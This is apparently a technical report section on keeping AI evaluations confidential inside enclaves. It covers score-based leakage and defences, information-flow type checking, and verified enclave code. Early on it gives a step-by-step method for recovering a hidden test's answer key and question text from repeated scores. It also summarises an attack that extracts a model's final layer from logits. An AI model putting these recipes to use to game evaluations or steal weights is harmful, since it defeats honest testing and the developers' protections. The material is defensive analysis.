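A run that releases one score divides the possible secrets into at most 1,001 groups, one for each score, and the observer learns only which group contains the actual secret. The observer therefore learns at most log₂(1,001), or about 9.97, bits. Sabelfeld and Sands classify such limits on the amount released as a coarser kind of "what" policy.

A uniformly random answer key holds 2,000 bits. After 200 scores there are 1,001²⁰⁰ possible records, slightly fewer than the 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, so learning the key for certain takes at least 201 exact scores. A developer can do it in at most 2,001 with a simple method. It needs models that can tell the numbered questions apart, for instance because each prompt includes its number:

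1. Submit a model that answers A to everything, and note the score.
2. Submit a model that answers B to question 1 and A to the rest. If the score falls by one, the correct answer to question 1 is A. If it rises by one, the answer is B.
3. If the score stays the same, the answer is C or D. Submit a model that answers C to question 1. If the score rises, the answer is C; otherwise, it is D.
4. Do the same for each remaining question.

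This takes one run at the start and at most two per question. If all four letters are equally common in the key, the expected total is about 1,500 runs. The developer can then build a model that scores 1,000 by looking up the answers, without learning anything about the subject.

Once the developer knows the answer key, it can also extract the text of the questions. For example, it can submit a model that answers every other question correctly but gets question 17 wrong if that question's first letter is in the second half of the alphabet. Whether the score is 999 or 1,000 then reveals one bit of the text. All these runs satisfy the function policy, because each releases the true score of the submitted weights on the submitted test. Qualified robustness doesn't prevent the leak either, because the harness has endorsed the weights.

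A tester can use the same weakness against the developer in a single run. It writes a 1,000-question test with only nine distinct questions. Eight of them appear 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 times, and the ninth appears 745 times. If the model answers each question the same way every time, the tester can work out from the score which of the nine the model got right. For example, a score of 750 can only be 745 + 4 + 1. Under the rules for the test, nobody may learn how the model answered any single question, and a policy that permits the score does not guarantee this. The harness could reject repeated questions, but a tester could rephrase them.

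### Limits on repeated scores

The most direct remedy is a query budget. Ten exact scores reveal at most 100 bits of the 2,000-bit key, but ten runs of the method above still reveal at least four individual answers. Murray, Tiwari and colleagues proved that a program that releases people's locations with random noise never exceeds its privacy budget, which is a limit of the same general kind. For an enclave, such a guarantee holds only if the program keeps an accurate count of past runs. A host that restores an old copy of the enclave's stored data also restores the old count, so the parties need a counter that the host cannot reset. They also need to notice when a developer submits models under a second name.

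Rounding the score to the nearest ten leaves 101 possible values, or about 6.66 bits per run. It hides most single-answer changes, but not those that cross a rounding boundary. If the true score is 254, one more correct answer raises the published score from 250 to 260. Rounding therefore slows the attack without stopping it, because a developer can change answers until the published score jumps and then use that position to test other questions one at a time.

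Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism in 2015 for public leaderboards, where competitors submit repeatedly against the same hidden test. The mechanism publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a step of 10 questions and rounding to the nearest ten, the published score never falls and has only 101 possible values. Over 2,001 runs, this allows fewer than 2⁵⁸⁰ different sequences of published scores, so the developer learns fewer than 580 bits, whatever models it submits. The one-answer-at-a-time method fails because changing a single answer can't raise the score by more than the step.

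One drawback is that a developer whose model has improved by five questions sees no change. Blum and Hardt guarantee that the best published score stays close to how well the best model would do on fresh questions, but they don't guarantee secrecy, and several hundred bits about the key may still get out.

Differential privacy protects each question by adding noise to the score, but the guarantee weakens with every run. If each run has privacy parameter ε, then t runs together have a parameter of at most tε. To keep the total at 1 over ten runs, each run gets ε = 0.1, and the noise in each score averages about 10 questions, or one percentage point on a 1,000-question test. Keeping the same total over 100 runs raises the average noise to about 100 questions, which is too much to compare similar models. The enclave also has to stop the host from restarting a run to collect fresh noise, since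 averaging many noisy scores recovers the exact one. Noise of this size does little to protect the developer's weights, because replacing one set of weights with another can change the score by as much as 1,000 questions.

All these remedies work best when there are few runs. For a high-stakes evaluation, the parties can fix the weights in advance, run the test once and replace the questions before testing the next model. The developer then learns at most 9.97 bits about any one test set.

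### What outputs reveal about the weights

A few scores carry far too little information to copy a model. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits, so copying arbitrary weights exactly would take nearly 13 billion scores. Real weights have some structure, and an imitation doesn't have to match them exactly, so fewer scores might be enough, though still far more than a few.

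Outputs richer than a score can reveal more about the weights. Before it picks a token, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The final layer produces these logits by multiplying an internal list of h numbers by a large table of weights, where h is much smaller than the vocabulary. Every full list of logits is therefore a combination of the same h patterns. Someone who collects more than h of these lists can work out h, which is part of the model's architecture, and recover the table up to a change of coordinates.

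Carlini and colleagues used this fact in 2024, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, to extract the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Their attack no longer works because OpenAI later restricted the interface features it relied on. But the algebra applies to any model with such a final layer, so a policy that gives the tester full logits leaks part of the weights even if the code has no bugs.

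In the 2026 trial, AVERI received the model's written responses, which hide the logits but can still be used to train an imitation. A gate policy can at least limit how much text gets out. If the gate passes 1,000 responses of at most 500 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 100,000, they can carry no more than about 8.3 million bits, or roughly one megabyte. An engine that secretly encoded the 8-billion-parameter model in its responses would then need more than 15,000 such tests to leak all of it.

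## How does an information-flow type checker find leaks in enclave code?

Proving noninterference by self-composition requires finding facts such as `done = done′` for each new program. An information-flow type system replaces that search with fixed rules that a compiler can apply automatically. The programmer labels each secret input, and a variable's label marks whose secrets it may depend on. The compiler rejects any program in which a secret could reach an observer who is not entitled to it. Someone still has to prove that the rules are right, but one proof covers every program that passes.

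### Labels and rules

The 1,000-question test needs four labels:

| Label | What the data may depend on | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Public facts only | Everyone |
| W | Public facts and the weights | The developer |
| D | Public facts and the test set | The tester |
| WD | Everything | Nobody |

The notation a ≤ b means that information may flow from label a to label b. P ≤ W ≤ WD and P ≤ D ≤ WD, but information may not flow between W and D in either direction. The join of two labels, a ⊔ b, is the lowest label that both can flow to, so W ⊔ D = WD. If the weights and the test set shared a single "secret" label, the checker could not stop the harness from sending the test questions to the developer.

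The label of an expression is the join of the labels of everything it reads. The compiler also tracks a program-counter label, pc, which records what an observer could learn from the mere fact that the current line runs. It starts at P. There are three main rules:

- **Assignment:** `x := e` passes if label(e) ⊔ pc ≤ label(x).
- **Branch:** for `if e then c₁ else c₂`, check both c₁ and c₂ with pc raised to pc ⊔ label(e). After the branch, pc returns to its old value.
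- **Loop:** for `while e do c`, check c with pc raised in the same way.

These rules reject two of the four fragments from earlier and accept the other two. Copy fails because k₁ has label D, `out` has label P, and D ≤ P is false. Branch assigns only the constants 1 and 0, which are public, but the program-counter label pc is D inside the branch, so both assignments fail. This is how the checker catches implicit flows. Counter passes because `done` never depends on `r`. Loop passes because its body assigns nothing and pc is back at P by the last line.

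### Checking the harness

Here is the harness with its lines numbered:

```
1  total := 0
2  i := 1
3  while i ≤ 1000
4      r := answer(w, qᵢ)
5      if r = kᵢ
6          then total := total + 1
7      i := i + 1
8  out := declassify(total)
```

The weights have label W, the questions and answer key have label D, `r` and `total` have label WD, and `i` and `out` have label P.

| Line | pc | What the checker does |
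|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P ≤ WD holds, so the line passes |
| 2 | P | P ≤ P holds |
| 3 | P | The condition is public, so pc stays at P inside the loop |
| 4 | P | The result has label W ⊔ D = WD, and WD ≤ WD holds |
| 5 | P | The condition has label WD, so pc rises to WD for line 6 |
| 6 | WD | WD ≤ WD holds |
| 7 | P | The branch has ended, so pc is P again, and P ≤ P holds |
| 8 | P | `declassify` lowers the label of `total` from WD to P, so the line passes |

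Without `declassify`, line 8 would fail. Line 4 passes only if the inference engine's code also passes, with inputs labelled W and D and an output labelled WD. Otherwise, the engine could write a question to a public variable while computing the answer. When one party hides part of the engine, as Google did in the 2026 trial, the other party cannot run this check on the hidden part.

Suppose an engineer wants to know when the model gives a malformed answer, and adds this after line 4:

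```
if r is not a letter from A to D
    then log := i
```

If `log` is public, the checker rejects the program. The question number `i` is public, but pc is WD inside the branch, and the log would reveal which questions the model could not answer. The checker also rejects a log that only the tester can read, because WD ≤ D is also false, and the failures would reveal information about the weights. The checker would accept the message to the developer about a corrupted number in layer 12, because the message and its destination both have label W.

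The programmer has to label only the inputs and outputs. Volpano, Smith and Irvine describe how a compiler can treat the other labels as unknowns. For example, line 4 gives W ⊔ D ≤ label(r), so `r` must have label WD.

### Why the rules are enough

Denning devised ordered labels and compile-time flow checks in the 1970s but argued only informally that they worked. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, restated the checks as typing rules and proved that every program that passes is noninterfering. The proof depends on two facts:

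- **Simple security:** an expression with label ℓ reads only variables whose labels are at or below ℓ.
- **Confinement:** a command that passes with program-counter label ℓ assigns only to variables whose labels are at or above ℓ.

Take an observer who can read variables with labels up to some level. For the developer, this level is W. Start two runs that agree on every variable the observer can read. The proof shows that each kind of command preserves this agreement:

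- If the program assigns to a variable that the observer can read, the assignment rule means the observer could also read everything in the expression. The runs agree on all of that, so they store the same value.
- If the program assigns to any other variable, the observer sees no change.
- If the program branches on a condition the observer could evaluate, both runs take the same branch, and the argument continues inside it.
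- If the program branches on a condition the observer could not evaluate, the runs may take different branches. By confinement, neither branch assigns to a variable the observer can read, so the agreement survives.

The argument for branches also applies to each pass of a loop, provided that both runs end. By induction, the runs still agree at the end. The argument works at any level, so one check gives a separate theorem for the developer, the tester and a third party. The first case fails for `declassify`, so the theorem covers only lines 1 to 7 of the harness.

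Snelting and Wasserrab (2008), in *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System*, checked the result in Isabelle for a small language without threads. They found implicit flows the hardest part. They also warn that the system produces false alarms, because each variable keeps one label for the whole program. For example, it rejects this:

```
x := k₁
x := 0
out := x
```

The output is always 0, but `x` has label D because of the first line. Using two variables instead of one fixes the problem. No checker that always finishes can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one, so some rewriting of this kind is unavoidable.

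Loop passes because the theorem is termination-insensitive. A stricter rule that allows only public loop conditions would reject Loop. The harness's loop meets that rule. The inference engine's loop meets it only if the engine always generates the maximum number of tokens and discards those after the end marker, because the marker's position is secret.

### When the host reads memory

Labels do not stop an operating system from reading a program's memory directly. *Automatic Enforcement of Expressive Security Policies using Enclaves* (Gollamudi and Chong, 2016) therefore adds enclaves to the type system of a small language, IMPE. A program passes the type checker only if it keeps secret data in enclaves and handles that data only with code in the same enclave.

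The proofs show that programs that pass the type checker are secure against an attacker who watches the outputs, and against one who also changes memory outside the enclaves, as malware might. The guarantee is weaker against an attacker who exploits a bug to change the enclave itself, because it covers only attacks that begin after the program has destroyed the enclave that held the secret. A harness should therefore destroy its enclave as soon as it has released the score.

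Gollamudi and Chong's compiler can also determine what goes into an enclave by turning the typing rules into constraints and passing them to a solver. Putting the whole program into one enclave always satisfies the constraints, but then more code has to be free of bugs, and secrets stay in memory longer.

IMPE also supports delimited release. Its rules allow `declassify` only on an expression that reads nothing but read-only memory. This blocks laundering, in which a program overwrites the questions before computing the score. The rules would also reject line 8 of the harness, because the loop changes `total`. The programmer would have to write the whole score as one expression over read-only weights and test data.

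Bembenek, Tsai and Zigmond (2017), in *Better Trust Zone*, tried to reproduce the security proof in Coq. They simplified the language by removing enclave destruction, policies that require a program to erase data, and pointers stored in memory. In their proof, they model two runs of a program together, each with a different set of secrets, and store a pair of values wherever the runs disagree. They then show that such pairs occur only in secret variables and only inside enclaves.

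Bembenek and colleagues found several mistakes in the original proof on paper. One rule, for a loop that behaves differently in the two runs, let the loop body execute at most once. The main idea of the proof survived, but the Coq version rests on six axioms, which Coq accepts without proof. One is that any function found in memory was there at the start or came from a well-typed part of the program. The team thinks this follows from the rest of their model, but proving it would have meant rebuilding that model.

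Both versions of IMPE treat outputs as simple values on a channel, but in practice the enclave sends encrypted messages through the host. *Information Flow Control for Distributed Trusted Execution Environments* (Gollamudi, Chong and Arden, 2019) gives the example of a program that sends an encrypted message only when a secret is true. The host then learns the secret from whether a message appears. The paper's language, DFLATE, therefore gives each channel two policies, one for the contents of its messages and one for the circumstances in which the program may send them. The harness may send secret contents to the tester if it encrypts them, but whether and when it sends a message must not depend on a secret.

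DFLATE guarantees a strong form of noninterference for confidentiality and a weaker one for integrity. The host can't read or alter signed and encrypted messages, but it can drop, replay or reorder them, so the integrity guarantee applies only to messages that arrive. In the test, a developer who runs the host could suppress a bad score but not change it into a good one.

Two later systems brought these ideas to widely used languages. In 2021 Oak, Ahmadian and colleagues presented J_E, which extends a subset of Java. The programmer marks the classes that belong in the enclave, the secret data, and the gateway methods that outside code may call. A hostile host can call those methods in any order and with any arguments, so J_E also checks for robust declassification and lets the programmer endorse data from outside.

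*HasTEE* (Sarkar, Krook and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with an ordinary Haskell library and an unmodified compiler. Enclave code and host code have different types, so Haskell's type checker keeps them apart. Results leave the enclave only through a function called `gateway`, so an auditor knows where to look for leaks. But `gateway` passes on whatever the enclave function returns, and the two types don't distinguish weights from test data. The enclave must also contain Haskell's runtime system, which Sarkar and colleagues had to patch because SGX lacks more than 100 of the system functions the runtime uses.

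### Pointers and jumps in compiled code

Much performance-critical code is written in C and C++, which let programs compute memory addresses freely. Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues work with LLVM, an intermediate language into which compilers translate C, C++ and Rust. They define a typed version of LLVM called SIR, which has two labels, public and private. It could have more labels, and the test would need them.

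Pointers make labels unreliable. Suppose a public log has 100 entries and the answer key directly follows it in memory. A program that reads entry 101 gets k₁ through a pointer with a public label. In a subtler attack, the program stores a pointer to public memory, reads it back as an ordinary number, raises the number's label to private, and turns it into a pointer again. The rules allow each of these steps. The program can then write secrets to public memory through a pointer labeled private.

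SIR prevents both attacks by dividing memory into a public region and a private one. The program stops if adding an offset to a pointer would take it out of its region, or if it loads a pointer that points outside the region where that pointer was stored. These checks add less overhead than full memory safety because they don't track the bounds of each array, but a private array can still overflow into another private array. In the test, such a bug could mix questions into data meant for the developer, so weights, test data and results that depend on both would each need their own region.

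Jumps cause a different problem. In source code it is clear where a branch ends, but LLVM code consists of blocks connected by jumps. Lines 5 to 7 of the harness become:

```
test:  if r = kᵢ jump to add, otherwise jump to next
add:   total := total + 1
       jump to next
next:  i := i + 1
```

A simple checker raises pc to WD at the first jump and keeps it there in every block that follows. It then rejects `i := i + 1`, because `i` is public. This problem, called over-tainting, can make the checker treat nearly everything in a large program as secret. But every path from `test` to the end of the function goes through `next`, so reaching `next` doesn't reveal which way the branch went. Nuzzo and colleagues give `add` a label that means "secret until `next`", and the checker drops it when the paths rejoin. Nested branches and loops add several such labels, each with its own end point. An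 early return inside a secret branch weakens the method, because the paths then rejoin only at the end of the function.

The first of the two attackers can read only the public region. A well-typed program satisfies noninterference against this attacker if it never uses `declassify`, and gradual release if it does.

If line 8 contains the only `declassify`, this is close to the gate policy for the test. The checker also rejects the harness that releases only scores above 900, because testing the score raises pc and `declassify` doesn't lift the restriction on pc. But it would accept `out := declassify(k₁)`, because `declassify` only copies a value and changes its label. The parties could have the checker reject any `declassify` outside the release gate, but they would still have to read the code to see what the gate releases.

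### Dividing a program between enclave and host

The second attacker can read all memory outside the enclave, whatever its label, as a compromised operating system could. To handle this attacker, Nuzzo and colleagues extend SIR with enclaves and call the result SIREN. Private data must stay in an enclave, and only code in that enclave may access it. Enclave code may still write to host memory, so the flow rules remain necessary. Processor registers can also leak secrets, because they can keep their values when control returns to the host. In SIREN, a variable remains usable after the exit only if the program explicitly preserves it, and the type rules forbid preserving a secret.

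Programmers write for SIR, without mentioning enclaves, and a compiler converts the program to SIREN:

1. It gives every instruction and pointer an unknown location, host or enclave.
2. It collects constraints from the labels. A private pointer must go in an enclave, for instance, and so must every instruction that uses it or that runs inside a secret branch.
3. It chooses a solution that minimises a cost the developer cares about, such as the amount of code in the enclave or the number of switches between enclave and host.
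4. It splits the code wherever the location changes and inserts instructions to enter and leave the enclave.

Nuzzo and colleagues prove that this translation preserves types: a well-typed SIR program becomes a well-typed SIREN program, which is then secure against both attackers. The theorem does not guarantee that the new program computes the same thing as the old one. For example, a compiler that turned every harness into one that reports 500 would satisfy it. They rely on their test programs for correctness. Their theorems also do not cover the next step, in which LLVM turns the result into machine code. Some verifiers reduce this dependence on the compiler by checking the machine code itself, and *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions* (2016) proposes automatic certification that enclave code keeps its secrets.

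All the proofs for SIR and SIREN were done by hand. Nuzzo and colleagues leave a machine-checked proof of the translation to future work, which would be useful because Bembenek and colleagues found mistakes in the hand proof for IMPE. The theorems are also termination-insensitive, so they don't cover leaks through whether a program stops. The region checks can cause such a leak, because they can stop a program when a secret offset takes a pointer out of its region.

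Both attackers see only the contents of memory, not which addresses the program uses or how long it runs. In the paper's password example, the program compares the codes with a function that is supposed to take the same time for all inputs, but the type system would also accept an ordinary comparison. Some type systems do track memory addresses, and their rules are stricter.

### Thirteen programs

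Nuzzo and colleagues built two tools and tested them on Intel SGX hardware with thirteen programs, including databases, encryption software and simple machine learning. The first, Inferno, works out the missing labels. It needed at most one label from the programmer for each level of secrecy, and it labelled every program in under ten minutes, including the largest, OpenSSL, an encryption library with about 426,000 LLVM instructions.

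It is encouraging that the programmer has so little to label by hand, but each label matters more as a result. If the programmer forgets to label the answer key, nothing else marks it as secret, and the checker can accept code that publishes it. Inferno can also find conflicts, such as a public function that calls a private one. It then offers three remedies: make the caller private, create separate public and private copies of the function, or declassify the result. Declassifying is probably the least work, but it removes the warning even when the leak is real, so reviewers should look closely at any `declassify` added to resolve a conflict.

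The second tool, SPLITR, divides the labelled program between enclave and host. When Nuzzo and colleagues set it to minimise switches between the two, the number of switches fell from 393 to 187 for OpenSSL, from 137 to 17 for a graph-search program, and from 53 to 1 for the password program. In the password program, the code in the enclave grew from 635 to 733 instructions.

OpenSSL took between 0.88 and 1.74 times as long to run as it did without an enclave, depending on what SPLITR minimised. Four short programs took about 40 times as long, mostly because using an enclave adds a fixed overhead. One machine-learning program became 120 times slower when SPLITR separated its calculations from its logging, because the two parts then had to exchange large amounts of data.

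These measurements show that the method can handle large programs, but the theorems do not fully apply to the programs measured. SPLITR does not yet enforce the region checks, so a buffer overflow could still carry a secret into public memory. It is also permissive about some LLVM instructions, including those for exceptions and global variables. Exceptions are especially concerning because they can create paths that skip the block where a secret label expires.

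OpenSSL may also be a poor guide to inference code. Nuzzo and colleagues count at most 0.16 per cent of its instructions as private, so SPLITR can put most of the program either inside or outside the enclave. In LZAV, a small data compressor, 89 per cent are private. An inference engine is probably more like LZAV, since nearly all of its arithmetic uses the weights or the questions. Almost all of the engine would have to run inside the enclave, as it already does in a confidential virtual machine, so the type checker would be more useful for a test harness than the automatic partitioning.

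## How have whole enclave programs been proved to keep secrets?

A type system's theorem covers programs written in a particular language, but an enclave runs the machine code compiled from them, and the hardware measures that code. The theorems for SIREN don't cover LLVM's translation to the final instructions. Other projects have tried to prove secrecy for complete programs, three of them at the level of machine code.

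### Checking machine code for leaks

*Moat* (Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues, 2015) presents a verifier of the same name for SGX enclaves. The verifier takes a program's machine code and a list of the places where secrets appear, and tries to prove that the host never sees a value that depends on the secrets.

The host is hard to model because, between any two of the program's instructions, it can rewrite the memory outside the enclave, change the page tables, interrupt the program and start other enclaves, any number of times. Sinha and colleagues modelled the SGX instructions and proved that a much simpler attacker can cause everything the real host can. This attacker overwrites all the memory outside the enclave with arbitrary values once before each instruction, and reads all of it afterwards. The host's other actions give it no extra power over the program, because the processor restores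 the program's registers after an interrupt and stops the program from continuing if the host remaps the enclave's own pages. Other enclaves can influence the program only through outside memory.

The main step of this proof is machine-checked. It requires that the measurement cover every page of the enclave and that the program never read the area where the processor saves its registers during an interrupt. An early proof attempt failed without the second condition, because the contents of that area depend on when the host last interrupted.

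Moat's security property requires that if the host writes the same values in two runs with different secrets, it also reads the same values in both, except where the policy marks an output as declassified. To check this property, Moat adds a mark to every register and every byte of memory, recording whether the contents may depend on a secret. Before each write, it inserts a claim that the address is not secret and that, if the address is outside the enclave, the value is not secret either. An automated solver tries to prove each claim for all inputs and all host behaviour. If a claim is false, the solver returns a run that demonstrates the leak.

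The marks can change with every instruction, which avoids the false alarms that fixed labels cause when a program overwrites a secret.

One of the test programs generates one-time passwords from a secret that a bank sends to the enclave. The enclave encrypts the secret and copies the ciphertext to the host's memory for storage on disk. The ciphertext is 64 bytes long, but the first version of the program read the length from a variable in the host's memory. By increasing the length, the host could make the enclave also copy out whatever followed the ciphertext on the enclave's stack, including the encryption key. Moat catches this because the solver can assign any value to the length.

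Fixing the length at 64 is not enough to pass the check, because Moat treats the encryption of a secret as secret too. It leaves reasoning about cryptography to ProVerif, a separate tool for checking protocols. The two tools divide the work:

1. Moat proves that the program does not leak the key.
2. ProVerif assumes that the key is secret, and proves that nobody on the network can learn the message from the ciphertext.
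3. The programmer marks the ciphertext as declassified, and Moat completes its proof.

Someone has to write ProVerif's model of the protocol by hand, and neither tool checks that this model matches the code.

Sinha and colleagues verified four programs:

| Program | Instructions, without the cryptographic library | Proof time | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notary, which numbers and signs documents | 147 | 3.2 seconds | 2 |
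| One-time passwords | 188 | 9.9 seconds | 4 |
| Off-the-record messaging | 251 | 7.8 seconds | 7 |
| Query that adds up amounts from an encrypted database | 575 | 55 seconds | 9 |

The query program is a little over twice the length of the messaging program, but its proof took seven times as long. Moat analyses the whole program at once. It replaces most function calls with the function's code and writes out each pass of a loop separately, up to a limit that it proves the program never exceeds. For the 1,000-question harness, Moat would have to analyse 1,000 copies of the inference engine.

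Moat assumes that the cryptographic library is correct and that an attacker cannot divert the program's jumps. It handles only one thread and does not cover side channels such as timing and memory access patterns.

### Confining a larger program

In *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions*, Sinha, Costa and colleagues stopped tracking individual secrets so that they could verify larger programs. Their verifier, /CONFIDENTIAL, proves a narrower property called information release confinement, which means the application can change memory outside the enclave only by calling `send`, a function that encrypts its input. The verifier treats all of the application's memory as secret, so the programmer doesn't have to annotate anything.

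The method divides the enclave's code into an application and a small runtime library. The application can be large and include buggy or even malicious libraries. It may use only four services, all provided by the runtime library: `malloc` and `free` to manage memory, and `send` and `recv` to communicate over an encrypted channel. The idea is that people verify the runtime library once, with as much manual work as necessary, and a tool then checks each application automatically.

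Sinha, Costa and colleagues did only the second half. They state what the library must do (for example, `recv` may write only to the buffer the application supplies) and assume that it does.

For the application, the tool has to establish three things:

- It never writes outside the enclave.
- It never reads or writes the library's memory, which holds the encryption keys.
- Its calls, returns and jumps go only to permitted places.

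The last requirement is necessary because x86 instructions vary in length. A jump into the middle of one can make the processor run instructions that the verifier never examined.

Few ordinary programs can be proved to behave this way, so the compiler inserts checks that stop the program if they fail. Before a write, the program checks that the address is inside the enclave and that a table marks it as writable. Before a call to a computed address, it checks that a function starts there. In earlier measurements, these checks added an average of 15 per cent to running time.

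For speed, the compiler leaves out checks that it classifies as unnecessary, such as those on writes to a function's own local variables, but it may misclassify some. /CONFIDENTIAL therefore examines the finished machine code and uses a solver to prove that every write, call, return and jump is safe, either because a check protects it or because it doesn't need one. If a compiler bug removes a necessary check, the proof fails. The trusted base therefore excludes the compiler but still includes the verifier, with its solver and its translation of x86 instructions.

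The evaluation covered three data-analysis jobs and three standard benchmark programs, each with 14 to 155 kilobytes of code. The solver proved 23,997 claims, nearly all in under 20 seconds each. It failed to decide another 45 within 30 minutes, 36 of them in the largest program, the compressor bzip2, and it raised four false alarms. Only the 38-kilobyte benchmark lbm passed completely, after about three hours. The theorem requires every claim to hold, so it strictly applies only to lbm. The team later used hand-written hints to prove nine of the undecided claims.

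Confinement does not cover side channels, including the number, size and timing of messages, so an application could still reveal k₁ through how many it sends. Sinha, Costa and colleagues suggest that `send` could pad its messages and release them at fixed intervals.

A more serious limitation for the 1,000-question test is that information release confinement doesn't restrict who receives the data. In a data-analysis job, the data's owner is at the other end of the encrypted channel, but in the test the recipients include the developer and the tester, who don't trust each other. Confinement protects both of them from the host but not from each other. For example, a harness that encrypts the entire test set and sends it to the developer satisfies confinement.

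### Proving everything the program does

In *Ironclad Apps*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014) verified all the software on the machine. They built the kernel, drivers, system libraries and cryptographic libraries, and ran four applications on top. According to *Ironclad Full Verification of Complex Systems* (2016), remote users get a guarantee that every processor instruction the service executes follows a high-level specification.

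Moat's notary program is adapted from an Ironclad application, and its only secret is the signing key. Moat proves that the key doesn't leak, but a notary that gave every document the number 7 would also pass. Ironclad rules out that mistake by proving that the notary follows its specification. It also verifies the cryptographic code that Moat assumes is correct.

A correct program can still leak, so the specification also has to limit what the program releases. Ironclad's database, for example, is proved to provide differential privacy to the people who contribute data. The equivalent for the test would be a proof of the function policy, which would have to cover the inference engine's arithmetic.

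Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues doubt that verifying everything from the ground up can scale to real operating systems. An SGX enclave avoids part of this problem because the operating system stays outside the enclave, but a confidential virtual machine includes one.

### Forgetting the previous user's data

An enclave that serves one customer after another can also leak data between them. Suppose a testing service evaluates several developers' models in one enclave without restarting it. If the enclave frees the memory that held one developer's weights without erasing it, a later developer might exploit a bug to read those weights.

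In *A Verified Confidential Computing as a Service Framework for Privacy Preservation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues use a principle they call Proof of Being Forgotten (PoBF). It requires "no leakage", meaning that no secret value ever appears outside a protected zone of enclave memory, and "no residue", meaning that no secret value remains when the job is finished.

They proved two theorems in Coq about a small model language with assignments, branches, loops, and commands to enter and leave an enclave:

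- A program has no leakage if it starts without a leak, writes secret values only inside the zone and aborts when an error occurs.
- If a program has no leakage, running it and then erasing the zone leaves no residue.

Both theorems follow almost directly from the definitions and are mainly useful as a checklist for real code. The model also omits raw pointers, on the grounds that languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors.

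The Coq proof covers only this model. Chen and colleagues built a framework in Rust for SGX and AMD SEV, but they give only short proof sketches on paper to argue that it meets the conditions. Three tools support the argument. The Rust compiler rules out memory errors in safe code. Prusti, a verifier for Rust programs, checks that the framework's code for each stage of a job matches its specification. MIRAI, a program analyser, looks for secrets in the data that the customer's task passes to functions outside the enclave.

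The framework gives each stage of a job its own Rust type and defines each operation only for the type where it belongs, so a programmer who tries to return a result before encrypting it gets a compiler error. The encryption key also has stages. It can be used twice, once to decrypt the input and once to encrypt the result, and then becomes invalid.

MIRAI is the weakest part. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it found one of four leaks through pointers and one of four through compound data structures. They argue that the check works in most cases because the framework forbids raw pointers in a customer's task. But MIRAI also missed leaks through `Box` and `Rc`, pointer types that are common in safe Rust. The framework also doesn't check for leaks in which a secret decides whether the enclave calls an outside function. A task that logs a harmless message only when k₁ is B would therefore pass.

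Chen and colleagues ran three realistic workloads: image recognition with the neural network ResNet-152, DNA sequence generation, and a one-gigabyte database. The protections slowed the single-threaded database by about 1 per cent on SGX and 7 per cent on SEV.

The ResNet-152 test shows that neural-network inference can run in such a framework, but it does not prove that an inference engine keeps secrets. The TVM compiler turned the network into a library, and 50 lines of Rust connected it to the framework. MIRAI analyses Rust's intermediate code, so it could not track secrets through the arithmetic in that library, which was not compiled from Rust.

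### A logic for pairs of runs

A relational program logic is a set of proof rules for statements about two runs of a program. Its basic statement, `e :: low`, means that the expression `e` has the same value in both runs. For example, if `x :: low` and `y :: low`, then `x + y :: low`. The proof must show that every value the program sends to a public channel is low.

This resembles checking labels, but the proof can also use facts about values. Consider:

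```
x := k₁ − k₁
out := x
```

A type checker rejects the program because `x` was computed from k₁. In the logic, ordinary arithmetic shows that `x` is 0 in both runs, so `x :: low` holds. But as with self-composition, the programmer has to supply invariants, which are facts such as `done = done′` that stay true as the program runs.

Verdeca, the tool by Murray, Ernst and colleagues that checks marked releases against a policy, applies such a logic to C programs with several threads. In their averaging example, two threads share a running count and a running sum. One thread reads secret inputs and updates both numbers. The other publishes the average once the count reaches six. Just before it does so, the programmer has written:

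```
assume avg :: low
```

Most verification tools simply take an assumption as true, but Verdeca requires the release policy to justify it.

The policy refers only to the history of inputs, so the proof has to connect the program's variables to that history. It does this with an invariant attached to the lock that protects the shared numbers:

- the count equals the length of the history;
- the sum equals the sum of the history.

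A thread may rely on the invariant when it takes the lock, and must make it true again before releasing the lock. The program checks that the count is at least six just before the assumption. The invariant then implies that the history has at least six entries and that `avg` is their average, so the policy permits its release. If the first thread sometimes counted an input twice, it could not restore the invariant, and the proof would fail.

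The underlying theorem is that whenever two runs start to look different to an observer, an earlier `assume` was false for that pair of runs. Every leak can therefore be traced to a marked release.

Murray, Ernst and colleagues say this example was about as large as any concurrent program that others had verified for secure declassification. Their case studies are roughly ten times larger. They include a sealed-bid auction server with a thread for each client, a version of the word game Wordle, and a program that trains a simple linear model with differential privacy. The last study applies an information-flow proof to machine learning, though on a far smaller scale than a language model.

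Verdeca checks C source code, so the compiler must be trusted. Its proofs assume that outside functions, such as those for input and locking, meet their contracts. They also treat signed integers as unlimited in size, so someone must separately prove that these integers do not overflow.

Verdeca's theorem assumes an attacker who only observes the program, but a hostile host can also interfere with it. For SGX, Moat showed that everything the host can do to the program amounts to overwriting memory outside the enclave. The proof could therefore account for a hostile host by treating each read from that memory as an input with an arbitrary value.

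### The harness's main invariant

The proof for the harness is similar to the one for the average. Let aⱼ be the answer that the engine returned to question j, as recorded in the history. Let "view" be everything that a third party has seen so far, and let a prime mark the second run. At the start of each pass through the loop, the following should hold:

```
1 ≤ i ≤ 1001
total = the number of questions j < i with aⱼ = kⱼ
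i = i′
view = view′
```

The second line describes one run, and the same statement holds for the other run with its own secrets. The last two lines compare the runs. The proof has three steps:

1. **Start:** `i` is 1, `total` is 0, and the harness has sent nothing, so all four lines hold.
2. **Each pass:** the engine returns aᵢ, and `total` rises by one exactly when aᵢ = kᵢ. Both runs then add one to `i`. Neither sends anything, so the views still agree.
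3. **End:** `i` is 1,001 in both runs, so `total` is the number of matches among all 1,000 answers. The policy permits the release of that number once the history holds 1,000 answers, which justifies `assume total :: low`.

The totals may differ between the two runs throughout the loop and have to agree only at the release, where the policy's exception applies. Verdeca forbids branches that depend on secrets, so the harness would also have to turn the comparison of aᵢ with kᵢ into a 1 or a 0 and add that to `total`, instead of branching on it.

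The second step relies on the engine's behaviour, so the proof needs a contract for it:

- It returns an answer to every question.
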